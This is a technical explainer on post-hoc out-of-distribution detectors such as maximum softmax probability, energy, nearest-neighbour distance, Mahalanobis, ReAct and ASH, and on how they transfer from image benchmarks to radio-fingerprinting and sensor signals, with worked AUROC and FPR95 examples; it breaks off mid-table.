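# Post-hoc out-of-distribution detectors and their transfer from images to sensor signals

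## What does a post-hoc out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it scored?

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, and it returns one of those classes even when the right answer isn't on the list. An out-of-distribution detector computes a number that measures how closely each input resembles the classifier's training data, and the user discards the classifier's answer when the number is too low. A post-hoc detector does this for an already trained classifier without changing its weights. Most of these detectors come from computer vision, where researchers compare them on photographs. Engineers who work with sound, vibration, radio and radar face the same problem, and some have begun to use these detectors too.

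Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by the traces that small manufacturing flaws in its hardware leave in the signal. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes an experiment in which a neural network learned to tell four radios apart. A fifth radio, absent from training, then sent copies of the frame that the four had used, and the network assigned 98.06% of the fifth radio's frames to device 4. An obvious remedy is to reject any frame for which the network's top probability is below 0.95. That rule rejected 21.19% of the fifth radio's frames for one type of frame and 5.13% for another (the paper's table and text differ on which figure belongs to which type). The remaining frames, about 79% of one type and 95% of the other, passed as coming from a known device.

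*Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric, 2020) explains geometrically why a classifier assigns an unknown input to a known class. Training draws boundaries between the known classes but sets no outer limit on their regions, so a signal from a new transmitter must fall in one of them.

Networks are often, but not always, highly confident on out-of-distribution inputs. In *Adversarial-Resilient RF Fingerprinting* (2025), a network trained on seven genuine devices gave visibly lower top probabilities to a rogue one, and a threshold separated the two groups well. However, the validation data used to set that threshold included the rogue device, and a receiver in the field wouldn't have such data.

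### New classes and changed conditions

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distributions can differ in two ways. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that was absent from training, such as the fifth radio. Under covariate shift, the class is known but the conditions have changed, as with the same radio in another room or the same machine with a different microphone.

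*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two kinds of shift using P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(C|X), the probability of each class given an input. Covariate shift changes only P(X), while semantic shift changes only P(C|X). This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation because, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, a shift in the classes naturally triggers a shift in the inputs. Real test sets often mix the two kinds of shift, as with a new transmitter in a new building.

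Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag covariate shift. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, argue that it should warn the user when a known transmitter reaches the network through an unfamiliar receiver, because the network's answer may be unreliable. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) instead counts known classes under changed conditions as ID and treats rejecting them as a mistake. Both positions are sensible, and the choice between them seems to depend on whether the classifier still gets the shifted input right. The choice matters a great deal for interpreting results, because rejecting a known device after a change of receiver counts as correct only under the first labelling.

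OOD inputs are also classed as near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) follows the usual grouping for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and its far-OOD sets include Textures, which contains pictures of surfaces. For a classifier of Wi-Fi devices, a signal from an unfamiliar device of the same model as one in the training data would be near-OOD, and a radar pulse would be far-OOD. There is no common scale of distance, so "near" in one field may not match "near" in another. Good far-OOD results also deserve some suspicion, because a detector can achieve them on photographs by responding to texture or lighting, with little sensitivity to the new class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*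 reports that even a simple model of low-level image statistics detects covariate shift almost perfectly.

### From the network's outputs to a decision

Most classifiers in this field have two parts. A long stack of layers turns the input into a vector of numbers, h, called the penultimate features. A last linear layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit, using z = Wh + b, where W and b are learned weights. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. For example, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a radio classifier of typical size, which turns a signal of 2 × 256 numbers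 into 128 features and then into 37 logits, one per registered device.

A post-hoc detector computes its score S(x) from one or more of these quantities. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the class probabilities, nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) uses the penultimate features, and activation shaping (ASH) and virtual-logit matching (ViM) combine features with logits. For all of them, the user accepts the input as ID and keeps the predicted class if S(x) is at or above a threshold λ, and otherwise rejects the input as OOD.

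The threshold has to be set on ID data, because nobody has a representative sample of unknown inputs. The usual method is to score a validation set of known inputs and choose λ so that a given share of them passes. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *IriSig-Spoof* with signals from Iridium communication satellites. They trained and validated on four days of recordings, set each threshold to pass 95% of the validation signals, and tested on the fifth day. Between 94.4% and 94.6% of the genuine signals passed, so the thresholds still worked well on the new day. Changing the hardware disrupts them more. Yao and colleagues point out that a new receiver lowers the network's confidence in registered devices, so a threshold set on the old receiver rejects legitimate traffic.

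The alternative to a post-hoc detector is to change how the network is trained. Outlier Exposure, for instance, adds outliers to the training data and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outlier inputs. Hanna and colleagues used a related approach for Wi-Fi devices, training on 10 authorised transmitters and 50 known unauthorised ones. They detected outliers with 98% accuracy on recordings from the same day as the training data and 80% on recordings from a different day.

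Training of this kind can work very well, but it needs OOD examples, and the result depends on which ones are used. Wang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure scored almost perfectly on small image benchmarks but performed poorly on large ones. They attribute much of its earlier success to overlap between the training and test outliers. A post-hoc detector avoids this dependence in principle, and it doesn't change the classifier's accuracy on known classes. However, some post-hoc detectors have settings to tune, and in benchmarks researchers often tune them on a few OOD examples.

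Some post-hoc detectors need data before they can score a new input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) places ViM among the methods that first need a calibration step, and MSP and ASH among those that act only when a new input arrives. KNN needs a stored bank of training features. Other methods combine a post-hoc score with retraining. Yao and colleagues use plain MSP to accept or reject inputs, but they also retrain the network with labelled signals from the new receiver, so their gains are evidence for the retraining and provide little evidence about MSP as an add-on.

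### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

From here on, in-distribution (ID) inputs are the positive class, a higher score means a more familiar input, and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

Suppose a detector gives 20 ID inputs these scores: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.41. It gives five OOD inputs the scores 0.89, 0.70, 0.62, 0.50 and 0.35.

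AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. This makes it easy to compute by counting the ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher, with each tie counted as half.

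| OOD score | ID scores above it (of 20) | Accepted at a threshold of 0.58? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 10 | yes |
| 0.70 | 17 | yes |
| 0.62 | 18 | yes |
| 0.50 | 19 | no |
| 0.35 | 20 | no |

There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The ID input has the higher score in 10 + 17 + 18 + 19 + 20 = 84 of them, so the AUROC is 84%.

FPR95 is the false positive rate, the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID, when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, which puts it at the second-lowest ID score, 0.58. Three of the five OOD inputs score at least 0.58, so FPR95 is 60%.

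So the same detector looks decent by AUROC and poor by FPR95. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, while FPR95 depends on a single point in the tail of the ID scores, so a change in one score can shift it sharply. If the ID input at 0.58 had scored 0.65 instead, AUROC would rise from 84% to 85%, and FPR95 would fall from 60% to 40%. These jumps shrink with thousands of test inputs, but the two measures can still diverge. Guo and colleagues compared a softmax-based score with the mean distance to the ten nearest stored embeddings (neither is exactly MSP or KNN as defined here, and they tested neither ASH nor ViM). The AUROCs were 96.7% and 95.5%, but at thresholds that passed about 94.5% of genuine signals, the softmax-based score also passed 16.8% of the spoofed ones and the neighbour-based score passed 26.0%.

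Scoring conventions can change the numbers. If a paper treats OOD as the positive class, its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the list above, the detector would have to catch all five OOD inputs to reach 95%, which means rejecting half of the ID inputs, so FPR95 becomes 50%. Yao and colleagues report the false positive rate at 90% acceptance, which is more lenient than FPR95. They distinguish this benchmark figure from the false acceptance rate in deployment, because they set the benchmark threshold on the ID test scores themselves, whereas a deployed system has to use a threshold from earlier data. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in practice.

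An AUROC of 50% means that the score ranks ID and OOD inputs no better than chance. Below 50%, OOD inputs tend to score as *more* familiar than ID ones. Sometimes this is only a sign error. A distance grows as inputs become less familiar, so it needs a minus sign to serve as a familiarity score, and leaving that out would turn the 84% above into 16%. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi use the opposite convention, in which high scores mean OOD, so the sign needs checking when comparing figures across papers.

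A real inversion is more troubling. Guo and colleagues saw several in a separate experiment with detectors that were not post-hoc but trained on examples of spoofing. Detectors trained on one or two indoor set-ups fell below 50% in some unfamiliar surroundings. The radios had not changed, so the detectors had probably learned signal strength and echoes instead of the transmitter. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi report another case, from a detector that reshapes features with a piecewise linear function. They tuned it on one day's signals from an unknown base station and tested it on the other day's, and it had an AUROC of 45.0% and an FPR95 of 99.5%. (They did not test MSP, KNN, ASH or ViM.) Only someone with labelled OOD data can know that the order has reversed, and it may reverse back under new conditions, so flipping the sign of the score to get 55% is not a reliable fix.

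### What the signals look like

Radio receivers usually record IQ samples. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two copies of a reference wave, one shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and stores two numbers for each instant, I (in-phase) and Q (quadrature). Together they give the wave's strength, √(I² + Q²), and its phase. A network can take I and Q directly as input. Guo and colleagues store each satellite message as a 2 × 2000 array, and Mondal and Sundaramoorthi feed their network segments of 512 IQ pairs.

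A multivariate sensor series has a similar layout, with one row per channel and one column per time step. A wrist sensor might supply six rows, three for acceleration and three for rotation. The order of the rows is arbitrary, unlike in a photograph.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers give it in decibels, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 0 dB means equal power and 20 dB means the signal has a hundred times the noise power. When a known transmitter moves further away, its signal arrives at a lower SNR, which is an almost pure case of covariate shift.

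Many systems first convert the signal into an image. The short-time Fourier transform cuts a recording into short, usually overlapping windows and computes how much of each frequency every window contains. The squared magnitudes form a spectrogram, an array of power by time and frequency. At 16,000 samples per second, a 25-millisecond window holds 400 samples and resolves frequencies about 40 Hz apart. A longer window separates frequencies more finely but blurs the timing. For sound, the common variant is the log-mel spectrogram. It pools the frequencies into bands that widen towards the high end, roughly as human hearing does, and takes the logarithm of the power in each band.

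An image network can process a spectrogram because spectrograms, like images, are rectangular grids of numbers. Its convolutional filters apply the same weights at every position, which suits photographs because a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the frame. This mostly suits the time axis of a spectrogram too, since a bark one second later is still a bark. It may not suit the frequency axis, where a hum that moves up can mean a different machine, or the same machine with a fault. The problem is worse in radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter partly by its small offset from its nominal carrier frequency, so a slight frequency shift can make one device look like another. In other tasks, such as recognizing spoken words, a higher pitch doesn't change the class, so how much a network should tolerate frequency shifts depends on what the classes are.

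## How do softmax confidence and nearest-neighbour distance work?

MSP scores an input using the output of the classifier's last layer, while KNN uses the features fed into that layer, so one may detect an out-of-distribution input that the other misses.

### Maximum softmax probability

For an input with logits z₁, …, z_C, one for each of C classes, the score is

MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

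The top probability of 0.94 in the previous section's example comes from logits of 5, 2 and 1. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no stored data, and the threshold is its only tunable parameter.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned against reading it directly as a measure of confidence. Because the exponential function grows so fast, softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a large lead in probability, and a network rarely spreads its probability evenly, even on meaningless inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. That number is badly misleading as a measure of confidence, but a detector only needs to rank inputs. Real digits usually scored even higher, so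 MSP distinguished them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%.

Their other image results were similar. With photographs of scenes as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 95% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100, which are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The digit classifier's AUROC ranged from 85% against letters in printed typefaces to 99% against uniform noise. Results on text were more uneven. A network that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles reached only 61% when the OOD inputs were weblogs, which are written in a fairly similar style.

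The same paper also tests the baseline on speech. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a recurrent network on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences, to output the sequence of speech sounds. For OOD inputs, they mixed the test recordings with street, train and other background noise at 30% volume, and also used a set of Chinese recordings. This kind of network outputs a "blank" symbol with high confidence at most time steps, so they left the blank's logit out of the softmax when computing MSP.

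They then repeated the test with a different network, a fully connected one that labels a single short frame of sound at a time. MSP did much worse:

| OOD input | AUROC, recurrent network (%) | AUROC, fully connected network (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airport noise | 99 | 75 |
| Babble | 100 | 94 |
| Car noise | 98 | 70 |
| Exhibition noise | 100 | 91 |
| Restaurant noise | 98 | 68 |
| Street noise | 100 | 89 |
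| Subway noise | 100 | 76 |
| Train noise | 100 | 80 |
| Chinese speech | 85 | 79 |

The two experiments differ in more than the network, so the network alone may not explain the different results. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a plausible explanation, though. Noise more than doubled the recurrent network's errors but raised the fully connected network's error rate only from 29.69% to 30.43%. MSP seems to detect when a network is making more errors than usual, and the fully connected network was making barely more. Whether that counts as a failure depends on which side of the dispute over covariate shift one takes.

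Hendrycks and Gimpel also built an alternative detector for the second network. They trained the network with an extra branch that reconstructs its input, then trained a small scorer on clean and artificially noisy speech. The average AUROC rose from 80% to 97%, even though the test noises differed from the training ones. The method changes the training and needs examples of noise, so it isn't post-hoc, but the result suggests that the network held information about the noise that the softmax output didn't reflect.

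They asked researchers to test new detectors on several kinds of data, because results from vision alone might not transfer. MSP remains a default across fields. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as a general-purpose baseline that is still not trivial to beat. *TS-OOD* (2025) includes it among eight post-hoc methods that it treats as independent of the type of data.

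### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a very common type of network becomes more certain as its inputs become more extreme. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged.

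The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into a finite number of convex, flat-sided regions, and the network computes one such function in each.

For almost any input x, the MSP of αx approaches 1 as the number α grows. The input αx moves outwards along a straight line, which cannot leave a convex region and re-enter it. There are only finitely many regions, so αx eventually stays in one. In that region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where the vector v_k and the number a_k are fixed. The gap between the logit of the class with the largest v_k · x and every other logit therefore grows linearly with α, which drives that class's softmax probability towards 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0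 give an MSP of 0.67, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.993.

The result has narrow exceptions. It fails if two classes tie exactly, or if the final region has the same v_k for two classes, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all the logits by a constant "temperature" before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, only delays the effect.

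They also measured how far out an input has to be before the network becomes 99.9% confident, by finding the smallest multiplier that produced this confidence on images of random noise. The median multipliers were moderate, at 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers (SVHN).

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to images, because it assumes that inputs can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. But when they clipped the enlarged noise images back to the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave over 98% of them a confidence above 95%. Sensor data may fit the theorem's assumption better than photographs do, since a source that moves nearer produces much the same waveform at a larger amplitude. However, receivers eventually saturate, and normalising the amplitude of the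 inputs prevents false confidence caused by large inputs.

MSP can still detect typical OOD inputs. The same CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 85.0% against house numbers and 82.7% against ordinary noise images. The AUROC fell to 3.5% only when Hein and colleagues searched the neighbourhood of each noise image for the version that made the network most confident. The proof shows that MSP cannot be guaranteed to detect every OOD input, but how often it fails in practice depends on the inputs it receives.

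### What the energy score keeps

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement for MSP that uses the same logits. The energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

A familiar input should have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its familiarity score. This quantity is a smoothed version of the largest logit and always slightly exceeds it. For logits of 5, 2 and 1 it is 5.07. (The general formula includes a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made the detector worse.)

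The two scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of MSP gives

log MSP(x) = z_max + E(x),

where z_max is the largest logit. In the example, 5 − 5.07 is about −0.07, and the exponential of that is 0.94 again. If every logit rises by 10, then z_max rises by 10 and E falls by 10, so MSP doesn't change. Softmax keeps the gaps between the logits and discards their overall level, and the energy score keeps both. Logits of 2, −1 and −2 have the same gaps as 5, 2 and 1, and so the same MSP of 0.94, but their −E is only 2.07.

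In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave nearly the same MSP to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and an image of a house number (0.99), but their values of −E were 11.19 and 7.11.

The standard training loss does not tie the overall level of the logits to the probability density of the inputs. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it stays the same if every logit for some input rises by an equal amount. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, and they also describe the energy as aligned with input density, which looks too strong. Training may well lower the energy of familiar inputs as a side effect, but whether the level helps detection is an empirical question.

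On images, energy usually separates OOD inputs better than MSP does. For a CIFAR-10 network, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and AUROC fell on Textures and SVHN. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 80.41% to 73.60% and AUROC rose from 75.53% to 79.56%. Liu and colleagues did not test KNN, ASH or ViM. They also trained networks with outliers to widen the energy gap, which lowered FPR95 to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 but is no longer post-hoc.

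The proof by Hein and colleagues also applies to the energy score. If the top logit keeps growing as the input is scaled up, −E grows with it, and the input looks increasingly familiar. They point out that no method that uses only the classifier's output can recognise these inputs.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

KNN takes the other route and ignores the logits. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, give this procedure:

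1. Run every training input through the network, divide its penultimate feature vector by its length, and store the result. The stored vectors form the bank.
2. Do the same with the new input to get a vector of length one.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from the new vector to each vector in the bank, and take the k-th smallest, r_k.
4. Use −r_k as the score, with a threshold set on ID data in the usual way.

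Because all the vectors have length one, the distance depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and about 1.41 for vectors at right angles. The rule is not specific to images, and *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies it unchanged to sound.

Using the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the nearest one prevents a single odd training example from making a new input look familiar. If k is too large, though, there aren't enough similar examples and the search includes dissimilar ones. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000, using a validation procedure from the Outlier Exposure paper, and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These training sets have roughly 5,000, 500 and 1,000 images per class, so the chosen k is about 1%, 40% and 100% of a class,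 which suggests no obvious rule for a new dataset. Some versions average the distances to the k nearest neighbours, but Sun and colleagues found that averaging made little difference. *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2023) uses the average for aerial and satellite pictures.

The method depends on dividing each feature vector by its length. On an ImageNet network, this normalisation lowered the average FPR95 by 61.05 percentage points to 38.47%, so without it the detector must have accepted almost every OOD input. Normalisation helps because ID inputs tend to produce longer feature vectors than OOD inputs do, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the bank holds (8, 4), a new ID input has features (14, 7), and an OOD input has features (3, 3). The raw distances are 6.7 for the ID input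 and 5.1 for the OOD input, so the OOD input looks closer to the bank. After normalisation, the distances are 0 for the ID input and 0.32 for the OOD input.

Sun and colleagues also give a theoretical justification. If k of the n stored vectors lie within distance r_k of the new one, the density of training data there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. A small r_k therefore means a high density. Assuming that OOD inputs are equally likely to fall anywhere the training data are sparse, they prove that thresholding r_k is equivalent to thresholding the estimated probability that the input is ID. This assumption is reasonable when nothing is known about the OOD inputs, but it is unlikely to hold for near-OOD inputs. For example, signals from a new device of a familiar model would probably cluster close to the training data.

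The obvious drawback is the size of the bank. ImageNet has about a million training images, and the network used here produces 2,048 features for each, so at four bytes per number the bank takes up around 8 GB. Most of it seems to be unnecessary. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the bank and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, the average FPR95 went from 54.68% to 54.32% and the AUROC from 84.37% to 84.59%. The total time per image, including the network itself, fell from 10.31 to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for MSP. A bank of about 80 MB is much more realistic for a small device, although a 1% sample of a modest sensor dataset might leave some classes with no examples.

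### Fitting Gaussians to the classes

Before KNN, the usual way to measure distance in feature space was to assume a shape for each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian to the features of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all classes share one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

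M(x) = max_c −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse of Σ rescales each direction by how much the training data normally vary along it, so the same deviation counts as more suspicious where the data hardly vary. For example, if the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance along a direction with a variance of 4, and 16 along a direction with a variance of 0.25.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians by noting that if classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian, so its success doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on the feature vectors, and every class failed it. KNN makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it doesn't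 require inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable. Mahalanobis needs less storage, because it keeps only the class means and one matrix.

The original Mahalanobis results also depend on two additions to the distance. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 89.88% for MSP, 93.92% for the plain Mahalanobis score and 99.14% with both additions. One addition shifts each input slightly in the direction that raises its score before measuring it. The other combines scores from several layers, using weights learned on validation samples. Converted to FPR95, the results are 67.5% for MSP, 45.5% for the plain distance and 3.6% for the full method. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes a later variant, Mahalanobis++, that normalises the features first, much as KNN does.

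### How the scores compare in Sun and colleagues' tests

The main result for KNN is a 24.77-point reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet compared with SSD+, a Mahalanobis method. However, both methods used a network that Sun and colleagues had trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. That training suits a method based on distances, but someone who already has an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it to get the benefit.

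For an ordinary ImageNet network with no such training, the AUROCs (in %) were as follows:

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.74 | 80.86 | 79.76 | 79.61 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 52.65 | 42.41 | 41.79 | 85.01 | 55.47 |
| KNN | 85.89 | 80.08 | 74.10 | 97.42 | 84.37 |

iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals, and SUN and Places contain scenes. Energy has the best average AUROC. KNN has the lowest average FPR95 (54.68%, against 58.41% for energy and 66.95% for MSP), but this is because of Textures, where its FPR95 was 10.90% and energy's was 53.72%. On the other three sets, KNN did worse than energy on both measures and had a lower AUROC than MSP. Without Textures, the average AUROC would be 86.2% for energy, 82.8% for MSP and 80.0% for KNN. Sun and colleagues did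 not test ASH or ViM.

KNN did better on CIFAR-10, where its average AUROC across five OOD sets was 94.55% with an ordinary network, compared with 93.05% for energy, 90.86% for MSP and 86.50% for Mahalanobis. The Mahalanobis results again varied widely between sets. By FPR95, Mahalanobis beat KNN on three of the five, including SVHN (9.24% against 27.97%), but did much worse on the other two, including Places (83.50% against 47.84%).

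Sun and colleagues attribute the weakness of the Mahalanobis approach on ImageNet to its many classes and complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less realistic. That may be part of the reason, but the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because results conflict even on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Liu and colleagues found that Mahalanobis beat energy there by 84.12% to 79.56%, while Sun and colleagues, using a different type of network, found that energy beat Mahalanobis by 81.40% to 66.03%. The OOD sets and the exact versions of the method may also differ between the two studies, and image rankings are unstable more generally, as a later section shows.

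### A toy classifier

A classifier with four penultimate features and three classes illustrates which inputs each detector can catch. Its last layer copies the first three features as the logits and gives the fourth a weight of zero. In the training data, the fourth feature always stays close to zero.

This example uses three inputs, each written as its feature vector. The ID input is x = (5, 2, 1, 0). The first OOD input, u = (5, 2, 1, 4), matches x except for a large value in the fourth feature, which the classifier ignores. The second OOD input, w = (3, 3, 0, 0), lies between two classes. To keep the arithmetic short, the bank contains only x, and k = 1.

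| Input | Logits | MSP | −E | KNN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (ID) | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5.07 | 0 |
| u (OOD) | 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 5.07 | 0.62 |
| w (OOD) | 3, 3, 0 | 0.49 | 3.72 | 0.44 |

MSP, the energy score and any other score that uses only the logits cannot separate u from x, because their logits are identical. This includes the nearest-neighbour search that *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) runs on logits instead of features. KNN on the features can separate them. The length of x is √30 and that of u is √46, so the cosine of the angle between them is 30 / √(30 × 46) = 0.808, and the distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.808) = 0.62. Another typical member of the same class, such as (4, 2, 1, 0), would be only 0.09 from x.

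Real networks can also ignore changes in their features, so inputs like u are possible. For example, the radio classifier of Yao and colleagues has a linear layer that maps 128 features to 37 logits, so the features can change in at least 91 independent directions without changing any logit. This doesn't show that real OOD inputs change the features in those directions, which may depend on the sensor.

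The Mahalanobis distance would be more sensitive to u than KNN is. If the fourth feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data and no correlation with the others, a value of 4 adds 1,600 to the squared distance. If that feature never varied, the covariance matrix would have no inverse and the score would be undefined, which is an extreme case of the instability that Sun and colleagues mention.

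The other OOD input, w, is easy to detect with MSP because its top two logits are equal, so its MSP can't exceed 0.5. Its KNN distance to x is 0.44, which is smaller than u's. A distance threshold of 0.3 would reject both u and w, but if members of the class were often 0.5 apart, a threshold large enough to accept them would also accept w.

Normalisation also prevents KNN from detecting inputs whose features differ from familiar ones only in scale. A faint copy of x, with features (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0), points in the same direction as x, so its KNN distance is 0 and any threshold that accepts x also accepts the copy. The copy's MSP is 0.41, lower than that of w.

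## How does activation shaping work?

Activation shaping edits an input's penultimate features before computing a score, whereas MSP, the energy score and KNN use the network's logits or features unchanged. It passes the edited vector through the last linear layer and computes a score, usually the energy score, from the new logits. The edit helps if it widens the gap between ID and OOD scores. Below, "activation" means a single number in the feature vector.

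### ReAct clips the largest activations

Activation shaping grew out of an observation about ImageNet classifiers. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) compared the average activation of each unit in the penultimate layer on ImageNet and OOD photographs. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet photographs but varied far more on OOD photographs, where a few units had very large values. These large values can raise the logits and make an OOD input look familiar, so ReAct replaces every activation a with min(a, c), where c is a fixed limit.

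Sun, Guo and Li set c at the 90th percentile of the activations on ID data, which was 1.0 for their network. They chose that percentile from seven candidates using images of random noise instead of real OOD photographs. Combined with the energy score, clipping reduced the average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised the AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. Clipping at the 65th percentile lowered the AUROC to 74.14%, presumably because it also removed much of what distinguishes ID inputs. On CIFAR-10, clipping raised the AUROC only slightly, from 93.57% to 94.27%. The comparison included MSP, energy and Mahalanobis, but not KNN, ASH or ViM.

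Clipping reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%. The user can avoid this loss by taking the predicted class from the original features once the detector has accepted the input. The same approach works for the other shaping methods. Clipping also limits the problem that Hein and colleagues identified, because logits stay bounded when every activation lies between 0 and c.

The cause of the peaks is less clear. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit by the mean and variance it had on the training data, and those statistics are wrong for OOD inputs. When Sun, Guo and Li recomputed them on a batch of iNaturalist photographs, the peaks disappeared and the AUROC rose to 99.59%. However, networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had irregular activations on OOD inputs, so batch normalisation can't be the only cause.

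### The three versions of ASH

ASH removes the small activations instead. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give this procedure:

1. Find the p-th percentile, t, of the input's own activations, and add up all the activations to get s1.
2. Set every activation below t to zero, and add up the remaining ones to get s2.
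3. Adjust the n survivors. ASH-P leaves them alone, ASH-B sets each one to s1/n, and ASH-S multiplies each one by exp(s1/s2).
4. Pass the result through the last layer and use −E as the familiarity score.

ASH computes the threshold t from each input, so it needs no stored data. A threshold computed from the training data did much worse on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 87.75% against 95.12% for ASH-S at p = 90.

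The ASH-S multiplier, exp(s1/s2), is larger for an input whose activation is spread over many units than for one with a few peaks. If the activations left after pruning hold half of the total, s1/s2 is 2 and the multiplier is 7.4. If they hold 40%, the ratio is 2.5 and the multiplier is 12.2. The exponential also matters, as multiplying by s1/s2 itself gave an AUROC of 92.31%.

Djurisic and colleagues apply ASH to the penultimate features, after the last pooling layer. Earlier placements did worse. Applying ASH-S at the third of the network's four blocks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 5.21% and the AUROC to 41.39%. At the usual place, the average AUROCs (in %) were:

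| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.99 | 79.00 | 92.46 | 74.36 |
| Energy | 86.17 | 84.91 | 94.57 | 81.19 |
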